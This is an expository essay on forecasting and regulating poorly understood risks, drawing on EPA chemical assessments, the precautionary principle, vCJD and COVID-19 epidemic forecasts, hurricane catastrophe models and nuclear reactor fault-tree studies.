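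He also argued that different laws require different judgments, so a single office shouldn't make them all. He has a point, since choosing an uncertainty factor partly means choosing whom to protect. But EPA had kept IRIS apart from the offices that write rules to shield its science from industry pressure. Under the new arrangement, an office can choose the toxicity value that determines how strict its own rule must be. Critics told ProPublica that polluters would use the memo to contest existing limits. They also had reason to question Fotouhi's impartiality, because he had once represented a company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA replied that he had met his ethical obligations and that any change to a standard would still go through public consultation.

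The limit for a chemical can depend on which harm the regulator bases it on. In December 2025, EPA (2025) proposed to base its assessment of inhaled formaldehyde on irritation instead of the IRIS cancer value, and argued that preventing irritation would also prevent other harms, including cancer. That is true if formaldehyde causes cancer only at doses at least as high as those that irritate, but if cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, some risk remains at every dose. The California Attorney General objected that the change would almost double the concentration EPA considers safe to breathe for a short time. EPA still found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers.

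The agency is also trying to work faster. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, reported in June that it had more than two dozen existing chemicals under review and had not finished any review by its legal deadline. In a leaked training video, a senior adviser told staff to study a chemical until the answer is affirmative and "when it passes, stop." Stopping early is reasonable if the first test is stricter than the ones it replaces, but dangerous if the later work would have looked for a different harm. The reviews still identify risks. In August the agency concluded that a chemical in mothballs and air fresheners may harm human development, according to Borst (2026), in *EPA finds air freshener chemical puts consumers at risk*. The same month, Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reported that the agency's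 usual estimates of cancer risk were missing from that year's air-pollution data.

### Chemicals with no record

All these disputes concern chemicals that have already been tested. For a new chemical, regulators often have to rely on results from tested chemicals that have a similar molecular structure and that the body is likely to absorb and break down in the same way. Suppose a new solvent closely resembles one that did no visible harm to rats at 50 mg/kg a day. The regulator might divide that dose by the usual 100, and by another 10 in case the resemblance is misleading, to get 0.05 mg/kg a day. Computer models do something similar with many chemicals at once, by relating structural features to past test results.

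The 1983 committee found that experiments supported a link between chemical structure and cancer for only a few classes of chemicals, so it recommended using structure mainly to decide what to test first. A screen can be good enough for that purpose but still unfit to declare a chemical safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypothetical new chemicals cause cancer, and the screen flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Testing the 260 flagged chemicals would find most of the carcinogens at about a quarter of the cost of testing all 1,000, but 20 carcinogens would remain among the 740 untested chemicals.

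Even these error rates would apply only to chemicals like those already tested. A new type of molecule may have no good analogue, and the analyst may not know which part of its structure matters. Regulators also usually check structural predictions against animal tests, and the two can agree while both are wrong about people. EPA's *Recommitment to Reducing Animal Testing* (2026) renewed the agency's effort to replace such tests. This spares animals and may speed up reviews, but it will also leave fewer new results for checking the predictions.

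### When the first step leaves out the harm

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they don't burn, and small amounts are practically harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability would let the gases drift intact into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from that light. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's history of 14 hazards, dates the first clear signal for action on CFCs to 1974, more than 40 years after they were introduced.

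A toxicologist who assessed CFCs in 1950 could have followed all four steps correctly and still have approved them. The assessment would have looked for poisoning and found that the harmful dose was high and exposure was low. The 1983 committee noted that an assessment might end after the first step if it found no adverse effect. A larger uncertainty factor wouldn't have helped. Dividing the safe concentration in a kitchen by 1,000 protects people near a leaking refrigerator, but the damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount released worldwide and affected people who had never owned a refrigerator.

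Mass can be a poor measure of dose for engineered nanomaterials, which consist of particles up to about 100 nanometres across. If a manufacturer replaces particles one micrometre across with the same mass of particles 10 nanometres across, there are a million times as many, with 100 times the total surface area. The dose in milligrams stays the same, even though the particles react with the body at their surface. Comparing materials by chemical formula can also mislead. Carbon nanotubes are made of the same element as graphite, but some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. An analyst who identifies the hazard as "carbon" will choose the wrong comparison in the first step, and may then measure the wrong kind of dose in the second and third.

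### Precaution and false alarms

The precautionary principle is one response to such failures. It holds that regulators may act against a plausible and serious harm before scientists have proved it. The European Environment Agency used history to argue for the principle in *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume traces warnings about radiation to 1896 and about asbestos to 1898, decades before governments acted effectively. The agency argued that the costs of prevention are immediate and fall on identifiable companies, whereas the costs of waiting come later, are spread more widely and are therefore easier to ignore. The second volume (2013) extended the argument to new technologies such as nanotechnology. According to a summary by PreventionWeb, companies now spread new products around the world faster, so more people may be exposed to a hazard before anyone understands it.

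Histories of neglected warnings can't show how often warnings are right. Critics of the precautionary principle say it leads governments to restrict harmless things, and they have published many examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 of these examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk was not real.

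In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner describe the only four cases that qualified as false alarms. In 1971 US officials, fearing the return of a crop disease, encouraged farmers to plant extra maize, but the disease turned out to be much milder than the year before. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that scientists now think doesn't operate in people. US regulators also held back the irradiation of food for about two decades. The fourth case was the 1976 mass vaccination against a swine flu that never spread.

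About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included trade-offs between two risks and alarms that no government had acted on. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers counted unsettled cases as critics' mistakes, though some might yet prove to be false alarms. They also excluded the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although vaccination rates fell in Britain. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Four out of 88 also isn't an error rate for precaution, because the 88 cases came from lists of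 complaints. Calculating that rate would require a count of all the precautionary measures governments have taken, which nobody has made.

Acting on a warning can be sensible even if the warning proves false. The swine flu programme cost about $224 million, including lawsuits over Guillain–Barré syndrome, which appeared more often in vaccinated people. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed 33,000 people. If the vaccine would have prevented the whole financial loss, and ignoring inflation, a 6% chance of another such pandemic would have justified the programme on financial grounds alone. One adviser had suggested a cheaper precaution, making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long.

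Precaution of this kind still depends on a warning, so it could not have stopped CFCs in 1950. Regulators can partly address this limitation by restricting chemicals for properties that would make any mistake hard to reverse. EU law, for example, lets them treat a substance as a serious concern if it breaks down very slowly and builds up strongly in living things, even without evidence that it is toxic. CFCs might not meet the second condition, but their persistence was measurable. By the early 1970s, before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone, the scientist James Lovelock had detected one in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory.

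## Forecasting epidemics of new diseases

Regulators can require a company to test a new drug before they allow its sale, but the first data on a new disease come from the first people who fall ill. Health agencies then have to forecast how many more people will fall ill, sometimes from a few dozen cases. When a disease passes from person to person, they have one advantage over banks and chemical regulators, because each case comes from an earlier one and so the early cases provide information about later ones.

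### From early cases to a forecast

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The generation time is the average delay between a person's infection and the infections they cause. If R is 2 and the generation time is five days, new infections double every five days.

Growth slows as people recover and become immune. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model tracks this by sorting the population into those three groups. In a simple version that moves forward one generation at a time, the number of new infections in the next generation is:

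S × (1 − e^(−R₀I/N))

S is the number of people still susceptible, I is the number currently infected, N is the total population, and R₀ is the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible. The term in brackets is a susceptible person's chance of catching the disease from at least one infected person. The run below is for a city of a million people, with R₀ = 2, a generation time of five days and 1,000 people infected at the start.

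| Day | New infections | Still susceptible | People each case infects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 7,900 | 985,000 | 1.95 |
| 30 | 53,600 | 887,000 | 1.68 |
| 45 | 153,800 | 511,000 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 46,900 | 240,000 | 0.46 |

In the model, the epidemic peaks around day 45 and ends after infecting about 80% of the city. An analyst on day 15 would see almost no sign of the coming peak in the case counts. The peak comes from the model's assumptions that people mix at random, become immune and don't change their behaviour when their neighbours fall ill.

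Early counts also show how fast an epidemic is growing but not R itself. Infections that double every five days imply an R of 2 if the generation time is five days, and an R of 4 if it is ten. To stop the epidemic, a government would have to prevent more than half of all transmissions if R is 2 and more than three quarters if R is 4. Investigators can measure the generation time only by working out who infected whom.

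Small errors in the estimated growth rate compound over a forecast. Suppose a country has 1,000 new cases this week. If cases grow by 40% a week, there will be about 3,800 a week after four weeks and 57,000 after twelve. At 50%, the figures are 5,100 and 130,000. If there were 714 cases last week, the growth rate is 40%, but it would look like 50% if 47 of those cases went unreported.

### Variant CJD and an unknown incubation period

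In November 1986 British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed made partly from other cattle. Experts at first thought people were unlikely to catch it. One reason, according to Smith's *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* (2003), was that people had eaten sheep with scrapie, a related disease, for centuries without apparent harm. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which was killing young people.

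About 750,000 infected cattle had entered the British food supply by then, as Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, estimated. The reproduction number was little help, since nearly all the victims caught the disease from food and not from each other. The forecasters, based at Imperial College London, instead used back-calculation, a method that other researchers had developed for AIDS:

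c(u) = ∫ f(u − t) I(t) dt

Here c(u) is the number of cases at time u, I(t) is the number of infections at an earlier time t, and f is the probability that the disease takes a time u − t to appear after infection. An analyst who knows two of these can work out the third. For vCJD, only the cases were known. Thirteen people had died of it by the end of 1996. If all the victims had caught the disease in 1989, and a tenth of them died within seven years, the final toll would be 130. If only one in 10,000 died that quickly, it would be 130,000.

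In January 1997 the statistician Simon Cousens presented one of the first forecasts, based on 14 cases. Reporters asked whether so few cases so far meant there would be few later. "No, we can't say now," he answered, according to Leff's account in the newsletter BioWorld. The Imperial group's upper limits then fell year by year. The table compares them with the deaths in NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), the official count by Britain's CJD surveillance unit.

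| Forecast used data to the end of | Deaths by then | Upper limit of the forecast | Deaths since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 | over 1,000,000 | 155 |
| 1999 | 56 | about 140,000 | 122 |
| 2000 | 84 | about 50,000 | 94 |
| 2001 | 104 | about 7,000 | 74 |
| 2002 | 121 | 540 | 57 |

The total now stands at 178, and the last of these deaths was in 2016. Deaths had peaked at 28 in 2000.

The limit fell between the first two forecasts, although nobody had measured the incubation period in the meantime, because cases rose too slowly for the largest epidemics to remain plausible and because the victims stayed young. If people of every age had been equally at risk, a long epidemic should have produced older victims. The stable age pattern suggested that the young were especially susceptible or had eaten more of the infected meat, either of which would make the pool of future victims smaller.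 In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (2003), Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues attributed the later drop entirely to the same age pattern and to two years of falling deaths. Because deaths had already peaked, they could finally estimate the average incubation period, at 12.6 years, with a range of 8 to 35.

The trend before the peak was misleading. Walgate's *Human mad cow disease rising* reports that in July 2000 the government's scientific advisers found cases rising by 20–30% a year. If deaths had risen by 25% a year from the 28 in 2000, there would have been about 260 in 2010, but there were three. The advisers sensibly declined to forecast the epidemic's final size.

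The 2003 forecast did well. Its best estimate was 40 more deaths by 2080, and there have been 57 so far. For the years to 2008, its estimate was 40 deaths, with a range of 8 to 138, and 44 people died. Adding data from a survey of stored appendixes, in which one of 8,318 samples contained the abnormal protein that marks the disease, raised the best estimate to 100 and the upper limit to 2,600. This made the forecast worse, because nobody knew whether a person with a positive sample would ever fall ill.

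Other groups had earlier reached much lower limits using different assumptions. D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, calculated that the cases so far were compatible with anything from a few hundred infections to several million. But if millions were infected, the average incubation period had to exceed a human lifetime. Most of those infected would then die of something else first, and the epidemic would reach several thousand cases at most. A French forecast of the same year put the total at about 205 and the upper limit at 403, close to the outcome. Cousens, quoted in innovations report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*, was surprised that anyone could be so certain. The French model also predicted that victims would become older, but by the end of 2002 they had not, so its accurate total is weaker evidence for the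 model than it looks.

Nearly every victim tested had the MM version of a particular gene, which about 40% of the population share. The other 60% might be resistant, or might just take decades longer to fall ill, so later forecasts had to account for them. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, modelled this group, along with infection through blood transfusions and carriers who never develop symptoms. They expected a future peak of about 11 cases a year, with a range of 1 to 65. Their median forecast was 390 further cases, with a lower bound of 84, whereas ten people have died of the disease since the start of 2010.

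Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, put the chance of no further cases at 48% and the expected number at 2.7. With a heavier-tailed curve for the incubation period, the expected number rose to 6.6. They also warned that the record of cases has become less reliable, because doctors can confirm vCJD only by examining the brain, and the share of suspected CJD patients who are autopsied has fallen from 70–80% two decades ago to below 10%. The one confirmed victim without the usual gene variant looked more like a patient with ordinary CJD. Infections in cattle are also hard to trace. Investigators spent months on a recent case on a Scottish beef farm and could not establish how the cow had caught BSE, according to FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026).

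The ranges given by the early forecasts included the eventual death toll. But one range, which Ingham (2003), of Agence France-Presse, recalled as having caused alarm in 2000, ran from a few dozen to 136,000 deaths and was too wide to give a health minister much help in choosing how much to spend. The low toll does not prove that the precautions were excessive. Britain cut exposure early by banning the riskiest cattle tissues from food in 1989, which may explain the low toll. The disease may also pass from cattle to people only with difficulty, as the 2017 review *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* suggests. The death count alone is not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

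### How COVID-19 forecasts did

COVID-19 gave forecasters far more data and let them check their forecasts within weeks. From April 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the CDC, collected forecasts from many teams and combined them every week. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

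Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, tested 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models included the hub's combined forecast and a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a margin of error taken from past changes. The researchers scored each model's whole range of predictions, penalising ranges that were too wide or that missed the outcome.

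The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only one to beat it in every state and territory. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. Models that used more data were not always more accurate, and three of the seven best individual models used only the standard counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Many teams were overconfident. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but for three models it did so less than half the time. For the combined forecast, it did so 90% of the time. The combined forecast was rarely the best for a particular week and place, but it was in the top half more than three quarters of the time, which is more useful to an official who can't know in advance which model will be right.

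Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Across the teams, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. Even these figures overstate the models' skill, because deaths follow infections by several weeks, so some of the deaths in a four-week forecast are of people who are already ill when it is made.

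The models were least accurate when officials most needed them. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Combining models can cancel errors that differ between them, but not an error they share, such as the assumption that current trends will continue. The hub had asked teams to allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change, but only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. A forecast can also change the behaviour it depends on, if people stay at home after reading a frightening one.

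### How large can a pandemic be?

Researchers use the historical record to estimate the chance that a new pandemic will begin, because none of these models can do so. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani and colleagues compiled epidemics since 1600, measured each by its deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and fitted a curve to the results. They put the chance of experiencing a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 at about 38% in a lifetime, or about 0.7% a year over 70 years. They added that the lifetime figure could double in the coming decades if new diseases keep emerging from animals increasingly often, which would take an annual chance of about 2%.

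Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied the death tolls of major epidemics since antiquity and found a tail so heavy that the average of the fitted curve is infinite. A real death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so they adjusted the curve for that limit and got a large but finite risk. They argued that it makes no sense to compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which do not multiply. They also thought the danger of an extreme pandemic should override conclusions drawn from SIR-type models.

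Suppose, as an invented example of a tail like this, that among pandemics that kill at least a million people, a toll ten times as large is five times as rare. Half of these pandemics kill fewer than 2.7 million. The average toll is about 22 million if no pandemic can kill more than 800 million people, and 47 million if the limit is 8 billion. The average therefore depends mostly on a limit that nobody has observed, but the chance that such a pandemic kills more than 10 million is 20% in both cases.

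The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Marani and colleagues' curve also has a tail too heavy for a finite average, but they used it to estimate how often pandemics exceed a given size, which doesn't require a finite average. A government can use that estimate to decide how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, but it can't safely multiply the frequency by an average death toll to get an expected annual loss, as an insurer would for house fires.

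The heavy tail is in doubt. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that curves without such a tail might fit equally well. Great epidemics are so rare that there may never be enough data to settle the question. The record also mixes medieval plague with modern influenza, though medicine and travel changed enormously between the two. The case for caution about the largest pandemics rests at least as much on the fact that diseases multiply as on any fitted curve.

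### Preparing for a disease that has no name

In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill, to its list of priority diseases for research. Laboratories can't develop a vaccine against an unknown pathogen, so researchers have proposed the prototype-pathogen approach. They choose one or two representative viruses from each family that might cause an epidemic, find out which part of the virus a vaccine should target, and test designs in advance. When a related virus appears, they adapt the design. In 2024 the WHO's advisers extended the priority list in the same way, assessing 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria.

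COVID-19 is the best evidence for the approach. Researchers studying the coronavirus that causes MERS had already learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. Vaccine makers applied this to the new virus, and the first volunteer received a dose about two months after scientists published its genetic sequence. The head start had limits, since large trials and manufacturing still took most of the year.

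Virus families can also cover viruses that no list of human diseases would include. In October 2026 France reported the first known human infection with Shamonda virus, which midges probably carried to the patient, according to IBTimes UK's *Shamonda Virus Found in Human for First Time* (2026). Scientists had known for decades that the virus infects livestock. It is an orthobunyavirus, as is the Oropouche virus, which has caused large outbreaks in people. The patient, who died, had a severely weakened immune system, so the case does not indicate a danger to healthy people. But if the danger grew, vaccine makers could start from research on Oropouche.

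Variant CJD is a harder test. It is caused by a prion, a misfolded protein, so it would fall outside all 28 virus families and the bacteria. But prion diseases form their own family, and knowledge of that family helped. Britain set up its CJD surveillance unit in 1990, before any known human case of BSE, because experts expected BSE to resemble CJD if it infected people. The average incubation period of kuru, a prion disease spread by funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, later proved to be 10 to 13 years, close to the estimate for vCJD. However, scrapie is also a prion disease, and because it had long seemed harmless to people, experts had thought BSE probably would be too.

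## Modelling accidents and crises that have not happened

Researchers who design prototype vaccines prepare for an unknown virus by studying its known relatives. Insurers, nuclear engineers and bank supervisors similarly prepare for unprecedented disasters by modelling them from things that have been recorded, such as wind speeds, pump failures and falls in house prices. An insurer uses a catastrophe model to generate thousands of possible disasters and estimate how often each level of loss will occur. An engineer uses fault and event trees to calculate the probability of an accident from the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause it. A supervisor running a stress test picks one severe event and works out the damage it would cause, without estimating how likely the event is.

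### Simulated hurricanes

The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) cited estimates that a repeat would cost more than $30 billion. Far more property was now exposed, and building methods and repair costs had changed, so insurers could not reliably estimate future claims by adjusting old ones for inflation.

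Karen Clark's solution was to model the hazard and the exposure separately. She assumed that the weather was stationary, and took the property from insurers' current books. Her hurricane model simulates one year at a time:

1. It draws the number of hurricanes that reach the US coast. The record from 1900 to 1985 contained 113, or about 1.3 a year.
2. It picks where each one lands. Several stretches of coast had seen no hurricane in those 86 years, but Clark did not assume they were safe. She smoothed the record so that each stretch took some of its risk from its neighbours.
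3. It draws the storm's central pressure, size, speed and direction from curves fitted to past storms on that part of the coast, within limits set by meteorologists.
4. It calculates the wind speed in each postal district as the storm moves inland and weakens.
5. It converts wind speed into damage with a vulnerability curve, which gives the share of a building's value that each wind speed destroys. The curve comes from engineering studies and depends on the building's age and construction.
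6. It multiplies that share by the value of the insured property.

Suppose a wind of 100 mph destroys 3% of the value of a certain type of house, and a wind of 150 mph destroys 40%. In a town with $200 million of such houses, the weaker wind would cause $6 million in losses and the stronger wind $80 million. If the number of these houses doubles, both estimated losses double, even if no storm has struck the town.

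Clark simulated 2,000 years and sorted the annual losses to produce a loss curve. These are her results for a hypothetical insurer covering $7.2 billion of property.

| How often annual losses exceed the amount | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1 year in 5 | $10 million |
| 1 year in 10 | $24 million |
| 1 year in 20 | $45 million |
| 1 year in 100 | $118 million |

The average loss was $9 million a year, but many years had no losses. An insurer that based its prices on a decade with few losses would charge far too little.

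The model's information about storms comes from only 86 years of weather, even though it simulates 2,000 years. Clark acknowledged that there was no real data to check the loss curve against. An analyst could test only the model's parts, by comparing the simulated storms with real ones and the predicted damage with claims from particular storms.

### Hurricane Andrew

Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane when Hurricane Andrew struck on 24 August 1992, according to *Twenty Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*, by AIR Worldwide, the modelling company Clark founded in 1987. Many insurers were still estimating their potential losses from their own limited claims, AIR's Churney and Ma (2012) recall, although population density on the south-east Atlantic coast had risen by 75% between 1970 and 1990. Hurricane Hugo had cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989,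 and people in the industry had come to think a hurricane could cost at most $7 billion, according to Insurance & Technology.

Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Clark told Insurance Journal (*‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’*, 2022) that AIR's clients didn't believe the estimate, and that one bet her five pounds the total would stay below $6 billion. The final figure was $15.5 billion, and 11 insurers became insolvent. Most of this account comes from Clark and AIR, who had a model to sell, but Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) gives similar figures of more than $16 billion in losses and 12 insolvent insurers.

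Clark's *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) argued that Andrew was not a freak storm. Hurricane Hugo's top winds had been almost identical, but Hugo hit South Carolina, while Andrew hit a single Florida county with more than half as many people as the whole of that state. The insurers' main mistake was misjudging their exposure, meaning the amount of insured property in a storm's path.

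Hurricane Andrew tested only part of the model. AIR knew the storm's track and strength when it made its estimate, so it had to work out only the damage. The estimate was 16% below the final figure, which is good evidence for the model's property data and vulnerability curves, but not for its estimates of how often such storms occur. The model did allow for worse losses, since its simulated storms included some in Florida that cost over $40 billion.

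Insurers adopted catastrophe models widely after Hurricane Andrew. Only three insurers, all small and based in Florida, became insolvent after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Churney and Ma credit this low number partly to the models. But insurers had also raised prices and cancelled policies in Florida, and the state had set up an insurer of last resort.

By 2016 some people in the industry worried that insurers trusted the models too much. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) warned that a one-in-100-year storm hitting Miami directly would probably cost over $200 billion, more than many companies' "probable maximum loss". A probable maximum loss is only one point on the loss curve, and actual losses can exceed it.

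Simulation also works better for some hazards than others. KCC, another modelling firm, argues that statistical models work reasonably well for hurricanes, which weaken predictably over land, but poorly for severe thunderstorms, which are small and develop quickly (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal*). Thunderstorms cost US insurers $51 billion in 2025. KCC offers AI-informed models as the remedy, but Rosanes attributes 80–90% of the long-term rise in thunderstorm losses to construction costs and litigation, which a better weather model would not capture.

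### Fault trees, event trees and shared causes

Clark had 113 real hurricanes to work with, but nuclear engineers in 1975 had no comparable record of meltdowns. US commercial reactors of the types then in use had run for about 200 reactor-years without one, which was far too little experience to show how rare a meltdown was.

Pumps, valves and switches fail much more often than reactors melt down, so engineers can estimate the failure rates of these parts. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for US ballistic missiles, and researchers now apply them to AI.

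Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and both pumps fail in 1 of every 10,000 bursts, an accident that combines these failures should happen once in 10 million years.

But the same fire, flood or faulty part might disable both pumps. If 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause of this kind, the chance becomes:

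0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059, or about 1 in 1,700

The accident is now about six times as likely, and adding more identical pumps hardly helps.

| Identical pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Shared failures are much rarer than single ones, so engineers have fewer cases to estimate their frequency from. A third pump of a different design, with its own power supply, would protect better than a third identical pump, because fewer causes could disable it along with the others.

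Around 1970, reactor builders and regulators argued over how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the reactor builder General Electric put the chance of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. For comparison, seven independent safeguards that each failed once in 100 attempts would all fail together once in 100 trillion attempts. One consultant to the regulators estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, after allowing for shared causes such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects. One such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

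### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted a credible estimate of the chance of a major accident. In 1957 it had published a worst-case estimate of 3,400 deaths and, based on a poll of experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. In the mid-1960s it tried to calculate the probability using two methods, but published neither result. One method gave one accident in 500 years of operation, and the other gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

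In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, using fault and event trees. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after it took over regulation, estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Many experts had expected one in a million, which is 50 times lower. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with shared causes, rather than from the dramatic accidents that had worried regulators most.

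The executive summary was more reassuring. It put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year for a group of 100 reactors, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. According to the study, its analysis couldn't be proved to cover every possible accident, but was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the risk.

After complaints from Congress, the commission asked outside experts to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues called the method sound but the margins of error "greatly understated". The study had treated shared causes inadequately, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as it claimed. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which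 pushed its estimates of risk up. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They also said that no tree can be complete, so engineers should aim to show that whatever they leave out adds little risk.

In January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the executive summary and calling the estimate of overall risk unreliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and operator errors. The study had identified both as major contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, credits the accident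 with reviving the method.

A ranking of accidents can be useful even if the probabilities are wrong. If every failure rate in a fault tree is too low by the same factor, the estimate of overall risk will be too low, but simple failures that involve the same number of parts will still be ranked in the right order relative to each other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such calculations with engineers' judgment. Its *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) estimated the frequency of core damage at five US nuclear plants.

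### Estimated and actual core damage

The study's critics and defenders agreed that its margins of error were too narrow, but disagreed on whether it overstated or understated the risk. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's central estimate was probably 12 times too high. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety standards, objected that such assessments assumed plant workers made far fewer mistakes than they did in practice.

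*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared estimates of the risk of nuclear accidents with the number that had occurred. In most plants' own analyses, the estimated frequency of core damage was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor per year. After 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, there had been three accidents with core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima is counted separately.

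At a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, about 1.5 accidents would be expected in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be 19%. The record is compatible with this rate, the highest of these estimates. At one per 100,000, the chance would be about one in 2,000, so the world's reactors as a group have almost certainly not been that safe, though a particular new plant might be. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers, and the reactors differed greatly in age and design.

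One earthquake and tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima, so it would be wrong to count the damage as three independent accidents. Sornette and colleagues point out that the usual analyses cover one reactor at a time, so they leave out shared causes like this one. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculations also can't account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it, and so underestimate the risk. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami flooded the backup generators.

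Sornette and colleagues also compared the financial cost of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents with a risk curve from the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s. Events costing over $1 billion had been about 100 times as frequent as the curve predicted. Part of that gap may arise because the 99 losses included lost production and damage to the plants, whereas the study's cost estimates covered only damage outside them. Three Mile Island, for example, wrecked a reactor but released little radiation, so its total cost was huge but the damage outside the plant was small.

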